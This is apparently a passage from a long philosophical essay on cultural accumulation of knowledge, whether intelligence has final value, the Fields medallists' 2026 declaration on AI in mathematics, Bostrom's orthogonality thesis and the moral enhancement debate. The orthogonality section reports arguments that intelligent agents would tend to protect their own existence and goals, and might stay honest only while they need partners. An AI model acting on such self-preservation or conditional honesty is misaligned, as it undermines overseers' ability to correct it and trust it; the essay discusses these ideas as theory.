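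Henrich had earlier built a mathematical model of why the size of a group should matter. Suppose that everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person, whose skill is *z*. Most copies are worse than the original. Let *α* be the average shortfall and *β* a measure of how widely the copies vary. With the distribution that Henrich chose, the best of *N* learners can expect to reach a skill of

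*z* − *α* + *β* ln *N*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Skill therefore grows from one generation to the next only if *β* ln *N* is greater than *α*. If the shortfall is five times the variation, this takes about 150 learners. If the technique is harder to copy and the shortfall is six times the variation, it takes about 400. A community that shrinks can therefore lose its hardest techniques and keep the easy ones, although nobody in it has become less intelligent.

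Henrich used the model to explain why tools in Tasmania became simpler after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia. Archaeologists dispute this explanation because a simpler set of tools is not always worse. People may give up a tool because they have found easier food or because it is not worth the work in their climate, and archaeologists cannot tell from excavated tools why people stopped using them. The Polar Inuit are a more convincing case because they were eager to have their lost tools back, which shows that they had still needed them.

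Other evidence links larger groups with more complex technology. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a study of Pacific islands in which larger populations, and those in closer contact with other islands, had more tools and more complicated ones. Larger modern cities also produce more new patents per person. But it is hard to tell cause from effect, since better tools can feed more people and inventors may move to large cities.

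Laboratory experiments avoid this problem. In three sets of experiments, people who could learn from several predecessors built up more skill at complex tasks than people who had fewer to learn from. One team started with experts and found that skill fell faster, and to a lower level, when each newcomer had fewer people to copy. Group size may make little difference for simple tasks, because almost anyone can copy them correctly.

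### What copying would do for machines

Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass any single person. On the cultural account, this is less impressive than it sounds if even the cleverest person could not have invented Inuit clothing, let alone modern medicine. The number of machines, their memory and their ability to share discoveries would matter more than the brilliance of any one of them. By analogy with Henrich's turning point, AI would become most important when systems could build on each other's discoveries, which might happen before or after one of them outperformed every human scientist.

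But machines could have all three advantages. The economist Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion in 2026 that the most obvious advantage of machine intelligence is that people can make more of it. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling, whereas a company can build another data centre and run more AI systems at once. Smith also pointed out that people can share only what they can explain to each other, while a computer can work with a large and complicated pattern without simplifying it. AI systems also start with much of what people have written down. So the cultural account may strengthen the argument about AI, because a large number of systems could transform the world even if none of them was a genius, and a big enough group might itself amount to a superintelligence.

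A copy of a program has all the skills of the original, so the shortfall *α* in Henrich's model is zero, and no skill would disappear as long as one copy survived. But identical copies do not vary, so *β* is zero too. They would make no progress in the model, where all progress comes from the few learners who happen to surpass their teacher. Machines would have to get their variety in some other way. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists diversity among the main influences on innovation, along with contact between people and accurate copying. Developers could give the copies different data and problems, but if the copies then shared everything, they might soon come to think alike. Muthukrishna and Henrich noted a similar risk for people, that too much contact can reduce the variety of ideas in a group.

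Copying is also useless unless someone is still learning from the world. Boyd and colleagues described models of a population in which the only benefit of imitation is saved effort. Imitation spreads for that reason, but as more people copy from other copiers, their knowledge goes out of date. In the end the population does no better than one in which nobody copies. Imitation benefits the group when people choose carefully whom to copy, improve on what they copy, or learn for themselves when that is easy. AI systems that learned mostly from each other's output could run into the same problem, however quickly they shared it.

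The written record is also limited, because much of what skilled people know is still not in any book. Franklin's library was no help with hunting seals, since none of its books were by people who knew how to hunt them. Anthropologists have since described the Netsilik's methods in detail, and an AI system could learn a great deal from these descriptions.

### How Zeiss makes its mirrors

The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. According to Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, if one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith claims that nobody knows how Zeiss does this, including the people who work there. In his account, many employees each have their own tricks, some of which they use without noticing, and only the company as a whole has all of them. *The emergence of collective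 knowledge and cumulative culture* introduces a collection of articles whose topics include this kind of knowledge, which a group has but none of its members has alone.

Smith's main evidence is that nobody has stolen Zeiss's technology. He argues that China would have hacked Zeiss if a blueprint were enough, and would have paid a few former employees millions if they could explain the process. This evidence is indirect, since good security and loyal staff could also have protected the secret. But Smith's explanation is plausible, and if it is right, Zeiss's rivals are in much the same position as the Polar Inuit, who knew what a kayak was but could not make one.

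Smith thinks that AI could change this. His example is American companies that refine rare earths, which are metals that are difficult to separate. Chinese refiners have spent four decades learning to separate them cheaply. If the American companies gave their workers smart glasses and gloves that recorded everything they did, and put sensors throughout their plants, AI could combine the recordings and suggest small changes. Many of the changes would fail, but the plants would keep the ones that worked and try again. People improved the bow and the kayak in the same way, but much more slowly. Zeiss could also record its own employees and collect all their tricks in one place for the first time.

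In Smith's view, this would depend on a computer's ability to handle large amounts of data quickly, and hardly at all on its "raw intelligence". But by the AI researchers' definition, a system that found better ways to polish glass would be more intelligent at that task, however it found them. Smith offers the idea as a possibility and doesn't claim that companies have achieved it. The AI would still have to test its suggestions on real glass or ore, and could do so only as fast as the factory runs. The workers would also have to agree to wear the glasses, and the most skilled might reasonably worry that the recordings would make them easier to replace.

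## Whether intelligence is itself part of what makes a civilisation good

Suppose AI learned from recordings of Zeiss's workers to make better mirrors than they can, and in time nobody at the company knew how to polish one. The chip makers would have lost nothing. Anyone who still thinks something of value had disappeared believes that human skill has final value, apart from the mirrors it produces. Claim (d) is that intelligence in general also has final value, as part of what makes a civilisation good.

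Whether intelligence has final value affects how we should judge AI. If intelligence has only instrumental value, only AI's results matter. If human understanding has final value, AI could produce excellent results and still leave people worse off in one respect, because they would do less thinking themselves. If intelligence has final value wherever it occurs, a planet full of intelligent machines would be a good thing even if nobody benefited from it.

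### Theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of it into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, with perfectionism as one way of explaining what belongs on a list.

Hedonists believe that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, so for them intelligence has no final value. Working out a proof is good for a mathematician only if she enjoys it. Robert Nozick objected by imagining a machine that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that they were unreal. He thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things and not only to feel as if they were doing them. If he is right, writing the novel may be valuable in itself, and writing takes intelligence.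 But the machine would also deprive you of real friends, so you could refuse to plug in without thinking that intelligence has final value. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from novels and friends if they believe these are valuable for more than pleasure, so the belief would be useful even if it were false.

According to desire theories, a life goes well if the person living it gets what they want. Intelligence then has final value for people who want it for its own sake. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all about her other options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. A desire theorist has to accept that counting grass is the best life for her. Anyone who thinks she is wasting her mind believes that using intelligence well is good for people whether or not they want to do it.

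AI makes desire theories harder to apply. Ruan (2026) pointed out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it has helped create. If a machine persuaded everyone to want only to count blades of grass, and then gave them the means to do it, it would be a complete success under the simplest desire theory. Some desire theorists count only what people would want if they were fully informed, but that would be hard to find out if people got most of their information from the machine.

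Objective lists contain things that are good for people for reasons other than pleasure or satisfied wants, typically knowledge, friendship and achievement. Intelligence fits less naturally on such a list because it is an ability, and an ability does little for someone who never uses it. Aristotle remarked that the crowns at the Olympic Games go to those who compete, not to the strongest people present. Critics find objective lists élitist because they imply that knowledge could be good for someone it bores. Some philosophers answer that knowledge benefits only those who enjoy or want it, while others answer that a theory can be both élitist and true.

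Perfectionists hold that what is good for people is to develop human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) includes Aristotle, Aquinas and Marx in this tradition. Aristotle's version rests on the function argument. A good flute player performs a flute player's function well, so if human beings have a function too, their good must lie in performing it well. Aristotle rules out growth, which plants share, and perception, which other animals share, leaving the activity of reason. He concludes that the human good is to exercise reason well, which he took to mean virtuously.

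Even if this shows what makes someone a good specimen of humanity, it may not show what is good for that person, who might be better off with pleasure or power. The fact that only humans do something is also a weak reason to think it is good for them, since only humans forge banknotes. If machines come to reason as well as people do, reason will no longer be unique to humans, but it is hard to believe that thinking would then stop being good for them.

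Thomas Hurka avoided this problem in *Perfectionism* (1993) by appealing to what is essential to human beings rather than unique to them. He counted rationality as essential, and held that people exercise it in forming beliefs and pursuing goals. On his account, a law of physics is more worth knowing than a stranger's telephone number because the law explains many other things. This makes intelligence valuable for its own sake, but only when someone exercises it. Aristotle set a narrower condition, that the exercise be virtuous. Intelligence in the AI researchers' sense, by contrast, is compatible with almost any goal, a claim philosophers call the orthogonality thesis.

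### Haydn and the oyster

Many people are surer about particular cases than about theories. In a guide to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, Crisp (1997) imagined a soul in heaven choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, win honours, enjoy field sports and die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but its life can last as long as the soul likes and will never bore it.

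Jeremy Bentham, whose hedonism Mill was trying to improve on, held that the value of a pleasure depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. Suppose that a minute of Haydn's life contains, on average, a thousand times as much pleasure as a minute of the oyster's. The oyster's life then overtakes Haydn's after 77,000 years, and after a million years it is about thirteen times as good. A different ratio would change only how long the oyster takes to overtake him. Many people refuse to believe that any length of oyster life could be better than Haydn's.

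Mill's solution was that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He thought we should accept that one pleasure is better than another if almost everyone who has experienced both prefers it, even when it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other. He expected these competent judges to choose the pleasures of the intellect, the feelings and the imagination over those of the body, and wrote that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". As Crisp explained, one concert could then be worth more to Haydn than any amount of the oyster's pleasure.

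The judges' preferences are only evidence of which pleasure is better, so the judges could be wrong. A common worry is that nobody can judge both sides fairly, because a philosopher who is half-hearted about drink cannot appreciate a life of drinking, and a drunkard who flicks through Hume cannot appreciate philosophy. Crisp replied that many philosophers he knew were capable of enjoying physical pleasures. This partly answers the worry, but those philosophers had all chosen philosophy, so they may not be impartial, and no judge has experienced the life of an oyster.

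The judges also might not separate higher from lower pleasures by whether they involve intelligence. Crisp would not exchange the taste of a good cappuccino for any amount of scratching an itch, though both pleasures are bodily. Using the test for every choice would also lead to poor decisions. A person who always took the higher pleasure would read philosophy until too tired to go on, and only then have a gin and tonic. Crisp thought Mill was wrong to compare pleasures in pairs, because a good life combines many.

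Haydn's life requires intelligence, since an oyster could not understand a symphony, let alone write one. But he also differs from the oyster in being cheerful, popular and well travelled. A dog in a loving family has none of Haydn's intellect, and many people might well choose its life too over a million years as an oyster. So the example gives some reason to think that the best lives need intelligence, but it does not separate the value of intelligence from that of music, company and success. Comparing the oyster with a joyless genius would separate them better, and it is far less obvious that anyone would choose to be the genius.

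If Haydn's pleasures outrank any amount of the oyster's because they require a more powerful mind, a superintelligent machine with feelings might have pleasures that outrank any amount of Haydn's. Under Mill's test, only machines that had experienced both kinds of pleasure would be competent to judge, and people would have no way to check their verdict.

### Societies with nobody in them

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an extreme case: a technologically advanced society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but no being who is conscious or whose welfare matters. He called it "a Disneyland with no children". Such a society might keep making discoveries, but nobody would be there to benefit from them or find them interesting.

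If a society of intelligent but unconscious machines would be worthless, intelligence is not sufficient for value. Hedonists would judge it worthless because nobody in it feels anything. Supporters of other theories would have to decide whether an unconscious machine can want, know or achieve anything in the sense that matters.

Someone who thinks that intelligence has final value could reply that a thing can be good without being good for anyone. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a world that contains only a stunning painting by Vermeer. Some people would think this world better than an empty one, and a great unconscious intelligence might be good in the same way. But others doubt that a painting nobody can see has any value, and even those who disagree are unlikely to think that a gallery of such paintings would make up for the loss of the human race.

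A more modest reply is that intelligence is valuable only as part of a conscious life. This view is consistent with Bostrom's example, and it implies that intelligent machines would not be valuable in themselves unless they were conscious. One could also doubt that the example is possible, since machines that intelligent might have to be conscious, but nobody understands consciousness well enough to rely on that objection.

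Bostrom had explained in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) how people might end up with such a society without wanting it. In his scenario, human minds run as software and can hire specialised programs for mental tasks such as arithmetic or writing instead of learning to do them. Eventually there are programs for making personal decisions. People who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient and lose out to those who outsource it. If the best programs happen to be unconscious, these "mindless outsourcers" could gradually replace everyone who enjoyed being alive.

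In the story, intelligence keeps growing while value disappears, although each purchase seems sensible at the time. This outcome depends on fierce competition, which a rich and well-organised society might be able to restrain, and on consciousness having little practical use, which may be false. Ordinary outsourcing has not taken the value out of anyone's life. A shopkeeper who buys a calculator loses nothing she cared about and has more time to talk to customers. She would risk losing something she values if she also hired a program to do the talking.

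### Animals

Animals provide the clearest evidence that a life can have value without much intelligence. A calf can be frightened or in pain even though it cannot do arithmetic. For a hedonist like Bentham, a pain of a given length and intensity is as bad in a pig as in a person. A civilisation that gave up cruel farming would therefore become better even if it became no more intelligent. Desire theories can include animals too, since a hungry dog wants food.

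Perfectionists have more difficulty explaining the value of animals' lives. The Greeks did not apply *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness", to animals. A modern perfectionist could say that each kind of animal does well by living in the way natural to it, so a dog needs to run, sniff and have company. But if all value came from reasoning, a dog's life would be worth very little, and so would the experiences of a human baby, who feels a great deal but can hardly reason.

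One solution is to have separate theories of what is good for humans and what is good for other animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers, such as Christine Korsgaard, have argued for this, but that most prefer a single account for every creature whose life can go well or badly. With separate theories, reason could be part of the human good without being part of a dog's. However, it would be harder to weigh a dog's good against a person's, which people do whenever they set rules for farms or laboratories.

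Bostrom took the suffering of wild animals seriously in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved most practical problems. He criticised people who want to preserve predators as part of nature's rich diversity by imagining advanced visitors who want to preserve Earth's human killers and death squads for the same reason. He wrote that this would be "appallingly callous". Protecting prey without wrecking an ecosystem would take far more knowledge than people have now, so intelligence could have great instrumental value for animals, although a gazelle's life could improve without the gazelle becoming more intelligent.

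### Difficulty and achievement

Using intelligence might still add value to a life that already has feeling. The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives the most detailed argument for this, in her book *Achievement* (2015) and several shorter pieces. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in a product. The blog post *the intrinsic value of achievements* (2017) uses a lottery to explain why competence is needed. Winning is very hard, and the winner did buy the ticket, but won only by luck. Goodyear's discovery about rubber also began with luck, but he was competent enough to recognise what he had found.

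Bradford (2012) argued in *The Value of Achievements* that an achievement's product does not account for all of its value, even when the product is as good as a cure for cancer. Difficulty matters too, because people have to exercise their will to overcome it, and she counts the will among the characteristic human capacities that perfectionists value. Competence also requires reason. In her 2015 book, she argued that using will and reason together is worth more than the sum of their separate values. She also accepted that a failure can be an achievement, as long as the attempt was difficult and competent.

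Bradford admits that it seems strange to value difficulty, since people usually try to avoid it. Digging a garden with a teaspoon is harder than digging it with a spade, but few people would admire it more. Great skill can also make a hard task easy. If a violinist plays a difficult concerto with little effort, her effort can't be the main reason the performance is an achievement. Some philosophers therefore judge difficulty by how much effort the task would take other people, while others give more weight to skill and to the quality of the product.

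If AI finds a cure for cancer, the cure itself is as valuable as if a human team had found it. On Bradford's account, it lacks the additional value of somebody's having achieved it. This may be a real loss, but it is small compared with the lives at stake, and no patient would agree to wait ten years so that human researchers could find the cure first.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

In mathematics, the choice became practical in 2026, as AI systems solved major open problems. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, published a declaration, which Tao, one of the winners, posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the subject's biggest problems, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026).

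The signatories wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal, conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem was a good proxy because anyone who did so almost certainly had new ideas. Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify those ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. A machine can now supply the solution without the rest of the process. The signatories feared that a rush of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They did not call for a ban, and thought that AI could also speed up genuine understanding.

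*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician William Thurston that expresses the same idea: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis knew from experience that mathematicians do not always act on this. As he was leaving the profession, he announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk, hoping that somebody younger would write it up as part of a larger theory. He later realised that claiming the result had removed the incentive to do so.

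The declaration doesn't settle whether understanding is valuable in itself or only useful. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, wrote that understanding the world is part of what makes life meaningful, but his main argument was about usefulness. He argued that people who do not understand a subject cannot tell which question they need answered. His example of a solution that nobody can follow was Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. Even if the proof is valid, it has had little impact because other mathematicians have been unable to understand it fully. Cohn's argument about usefulness would weaken if machines learned to explain their proofs well, or to work out what people need to know.

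Cohn didn't mind who found the answer. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving a problem he had worked on for many years, and he was glad because her solution taught him so much. His concern is therefore different from Bradford's, since a whole profession can share an understanding of a proof, even one from a machine, while an achievement belongs to the people who did the difficult thing.

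Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers 2026), he recalled trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He started with the differences between successive cubes, which are 7, 19, 37, 61 and so on, to see why none of them is itself a cube. The differences between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, and the differences between those are always 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences also leads to a constant for fourth powers, fifth powers and the rest. None of this proved the theorem, but when he met the subject again in his studies, he understood it much better because he had discovered it himself.

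Gowers nevertheless refused to sign, because he did not think understanding is the goal for every mathematician. Some mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end, while others mainly want to understand and see problems as the means. He thought it had been good for mathematics to have both, and did not want to tell many colleagues, and himself, that their temperament was wrong.

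### Cures and proofs whoever finds them

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, thought such arguments would sound odd in medicine. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he imagined cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but insist that what really matters is the human process of running experiments and the understanding it brings. He argued that keeping AI away from mathematical problems is just as hard to justify if those problems matter to the public, and that if they don't, it is hard to explain why mathematicians should study them at all. He was criticising people who want to reserve certain problems for humans or ban AI from mathematics, so he was not directly answering the declaration. He also pointed out that people can study and build on a readable proof even if a machine wrote it.

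The comparison is convincing for mathematics with practical uses. Twelve days before signing the declaration, Duminil-Copin (2026) wrote in *Care for a little more AI?* that it would be absurd to deny that AI will help with some urgent applied problems. He was less sure that the rest of mathematics needs a rapid spread of machine-made proofs. The rest differs from applied work because a theorem without applications does nothing for anyone until somebody understands it, whereas a drug works even in a patient who knows no biochemistry.

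Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thought that a truth can be worth having even if nobody fully understands it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he called understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of symmetry, rests on thousands of pages of argument that no individual can fully absorb. In the other response, Levent Doğan agreed with the medallists that understanding matters more than results, but objected that universities and journals had spent decades rewarding results. He wrote that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing what those institutions had asked for.

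Results and understanding need not compete, since mathematicians can study a proof after a machine has found it. Motivation is a harder problem. Students have spent years on difficult problems partly because they hoped to be the first to solve one, and they came to understand mathematics along the way. Fewer may make that effort if a machine can solve the same problems in an afternoon. If Cohn is right that nobody can use mathematics well without understanding it, that would be a loss even for people who care only about results.

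### When nothing needs doing

*Deep Utopia* describes a world where machines are better than people at almost everything. Bostrom didn't regard the loss of paid work as the main difficulty, because children and retired people already live well without jobs. But machines would also make much of the effort people put into their spare time unnecessary. If a pill made everyone fit, for example, nobody would need to exercise.

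He thought a good deal would remain. People could still have pleasure and interesting experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as they do in games. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a robot that drops it in would not help. Other purposes would come from relationships and traditions. If a woman has promised her father to tend his grave herself, a machine cannot keep the promise for her.

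Chess suggests that he is at least partly right. Computers have been able to beat the best human players since the 1990s, yet people still spend years learning the game and admire those who play it well. By Bradford's standard, beating another person at chess is as much an achievement as it ever was, because it is no easier. But nobody needed a chess player to win, whereas a medical researcher works for patients who need a cure. If a machine has already found the cure, she loses that reason to work, and playing a game cannot restore it.

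## Whether more intelligence makes a civilisation better or only more powerful

Much of what intelligence produces is harmful, although some of its products, such as a cure for cancer, would be good whoever found them. Nuclear weapons depend on some of the best physics of the twentieth century. A factory farm that keeps tens of thousands of chickens in one shed needs genetics, nutritional science, vaccines and automatic ventilation. These are products of human intelligence as much as vaccines and symphonies are, so the first premise is as true of civilisation's harms as of its goods.

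Some of these harms were intended and others were not. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* traces both kinds to humanity's success in science and technology. People built nuclear and biological weapons to destroy, whereas climate change and antibiotic resistance continue largely because people are slow to change their behaviour. Factory farming is somewhere in between, because few farmers want animals to suffer, but they want to produce cheap meat and its price does not reflect the suffering.

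Intelligence produced both the benefits of civilisation and its weapons. The benefits are no better a reason to expect more good from AI than the weapons are to expect more harm, unless intelligence itself leads whoever has it towards good goals.

### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that more intelligence need not make a civilisation better. Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal" in the sense that, if they were the two axes of a graph, almost every point would represent a possible agent. Bostrom's examples include a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip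 machine could be a superb physicist, because physics would help it make paperclips.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" much as AI researchers do, to mean a skill that an agent can use for any end. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

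Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. It does not predict that intelligent machines will be wicked or have random goals, or imply that developers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine that counts sand than one with human values. He also thought people could predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its final goal. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it continues to exist and keeps that goal, so most intelligent agents would have reason to protect their existence and their goals.

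### Whether reason leads to moral truth

Many philosophers have hoped that reason leads towards morality. A good enough mathematician can see that a proof is valid, and perhaps a good enough mind would see that cruelty is wrong, and stop being cruel. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) points out that this requires three things to be true together:

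- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (a form of moral cognitivism).
- Any such agent that knows them will act on them (a form of moral internalism).

The paper calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute all three. It defends Bostrom but acknowledges that part of its defence is circular. That part assumes that a machine could keep a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, which would be false if moral knowledge could change the goals of any sufficiently intelligent agent.

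David Hume would have rejected the third claim, because he held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom's thesis fits well with Hume's view but does not depend on it. Even if moral beliefs can motivate action on their own, an agent might have other desires that override them, or might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

Bostrom borrowed a character from Derek Parfit to separate intelligence from reason in a fuller sense. The man cares about pain normally, except that he doesn't mind the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday, although he will suffer as much as anyone else when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be brilliant at arranging his life so that all his pain fell on Tuesdays. Someone who thinks a fully rational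 agent must be moral can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis and say that the paperclip machine isn't fully rational, though the machine would be just as dangerous.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the paperclip story is "highly unrealistic" because it completely separates intelligence from values. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This is a fair point about how minds arise, and a machine that learns from human writing may pick up human concerns along with human skills. But these values need not be moral. A fox, for example, uses its intelligence to meet its own needs at the expense of hens.

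An agent's surroundings could also influence its goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, on which almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak version, on which each combination is possible in some environment. Its counterexamples apply only to the strong version. Bostrom had already described a case where surroundings matter. If other agents can inspect an agent's goals and refuse to deal with anyone they cannot trust, the agent may benefit from adopting promise-keeping as a final goal. A society that rewarded honesty might therefore make clever agents more honest, at least while they needed partners, but an agent powerful enough to take what it wanted would have less reason to change.

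### Why greater knowledge could be dangerous

The orthogonality thesis is about possible minds. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made an argument about actual people, and about what might happen if drugs, implants or genetic changes made them cleverer. The philosopher Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quoted its five steps before attacking them. In brief, they are:

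1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed up science.
3. In a population as large as the Earth's, some people are bound to want to cause such harm, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can yet bring about moral improvement on that scale, and nobody is likely to be able to soon.
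5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement would add to the danger, until people find and apply effective means of moral enhancement.

A simple calculation shows how the second and third steps work together. Suppose that *N* people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each independently has a probability *p* of trying in a given year. The probability that at least one of them tries is

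1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose each person with the means to destroy life on Earth has a one-in-a-million chance of using them, independently of everyone else. If a thousand people have the means, the probability that at least one uses them is about 0.1%. If a million people have them, it is about 63%, even though no individual has become more likely to use them. These numbers are invented, but Persson and Savulescu expected that perhaps millions of people would gain this power during this century, and they listed AI among the means.

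Harris concentrated on the first step. Persson and Savulescu had written that a gunman killed 32 people in a couple of minutes at Virginia Tech in 2007, and that people can almost never save as many lives in that time. Harris called this claim "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit with 290 people on board. Smallpox killed perhaps 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it.

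Persson and Savulescu (2011) replied in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that people can rarely rescue others, because a rescuer needs an emergency and has to be in a position to stop it, whereas almost any driver could kill several people on any day. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year programme that had to reach every country, whereas starting an epidemic would take less time and less medical knowledge. They compared a human life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. The worst possible act, which they called "Ultimate Harm", would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. No act could do as much good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever.

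Persson and Savulescu argue more convincingly about single acts, where harm is easier to do than good. But the total amount of good and harm also depends on how often people attempt each. Hardly any drivers steer into a crowd, while millions of people go to work every day to treat the sick or grow food. Good could therefore far exceed harm even though harm is easier. The exception is harm so large that a single success would outweigh all that good, which is what Persson and Savulescu worried about most.

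### The costs of waiting

Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, argued that Persson and Savulescu had overlooked the dangers of doing without enhancement. She thought that stopping climate change might require more capable scientists and economists, in which case holding back cognitive enhancement could threaten human survival. Biological methods of moral enhancement would also require much more science. Pursuing that science would increase the danger that moral enhancement is supposed to remove, but the methods can't be developed without it. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argued that holding back cognitive enhancement threatens the development of moral enhancement.

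Fenton also objected to Persson and Savulescu's comparison of scientific progress to a lottery. They had written that it would be "almost crazy" to enter a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a small amount. They thought the gain from scientific progress was similarly small, because it would only slightly improve a quality of life that was already high. Fenton replied that a great many people have no such quality of life. For someone whose crops have failed or whose child has an incurable disease, the benefit could be very large. This is a strong objection to the comparison, though a larger benefit would not necessarily justify the risk if the possible loss included everyone. Persson and Savulescu later defended giving special weight to even slight risks of a major catastrophe.

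Harris also worried about delay, since people die every day of causes that faster science might have prevented. Persson and Savulescu replied that they had called progress worse only "in one respect" and had never recommended putting science on hold. They wanted some of it directed towards moral enhancement. However, they had since speculated that technological development has been for the worse overall since about the mid-twentieth century, when it first made Ultimate Harm possible. They thought this would remain so until people could handle such power responsibly.

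Harris expected cognitive enhancement to reduce the number of careless people, who can cause disasters without wishing anyone harm. The astronomer Martin Rees had warned that a global village will have its "global village idiots", and that one might be too many. Persson and Savulescu agreed that incompetence was dangerous, but said they had claimed only that moral improvement was necessary, not that it would be sufficient. So more intelligence could reduce accidents while making deliberate attacks more destructive.

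### Whether the two kinds of enhancement can be separated

The argument assumes that people could become cleverer without becoming better. Harris doubted this because he thought much immorality rests on mistakes. Racists, for example, usually hold false beliefs about other groups, and he thought education had greatly reduced racism. Persson and Savulescu agreed that education helps, but argued that people can remain hostile to outsiders even when they know their hostility is unjustified. They cited the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. In their view, being good also requires wanting to do what is right strongly enough to overcome selfishness and prejudice.

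Persson and Savulescu also thought that people had improved little since the time of Confucius and Socrates, compared with the progress of technology. But they quoted Pinker's estimate that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had killed the same proportion of people as wars in a typical tribal society. This suggests a large improvement in one respect, though it may owe as much to governments and courts as to clearer thinking. Persson and Savulescu replied that a single outbreak of violence could now end all life.

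Carter and Gordon argued in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that the two kinds of enhancement overlap by nature. Cognitive enhancement aims at a mind that works well, which takes more than knowing many facts. They imagined Derek, who has memorised so many sports statistics that he can no longer keep up his friendships or make everyday decisions. He lacks practical wisdom, the knowledge of how to live well. Most writers on wisdom hold that a wise person cannot be wicked, so if cognitive enhancement includes wisdom, it also makes people morally better.

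Carter and Gordon also argued for the overlap from the other direction. Persson and Savulescu wanted to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which involve emotions such as gratitude and anger. On a widely held view, emotions contain judgements. Being angry with someone is at least partly judging that they have done wrong, so improving anger would partly mean improving judgement. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* answers a similar argument from Harris by saying that an emotion can have cognitive content and causes and still be changed directly, for instance by a drug.

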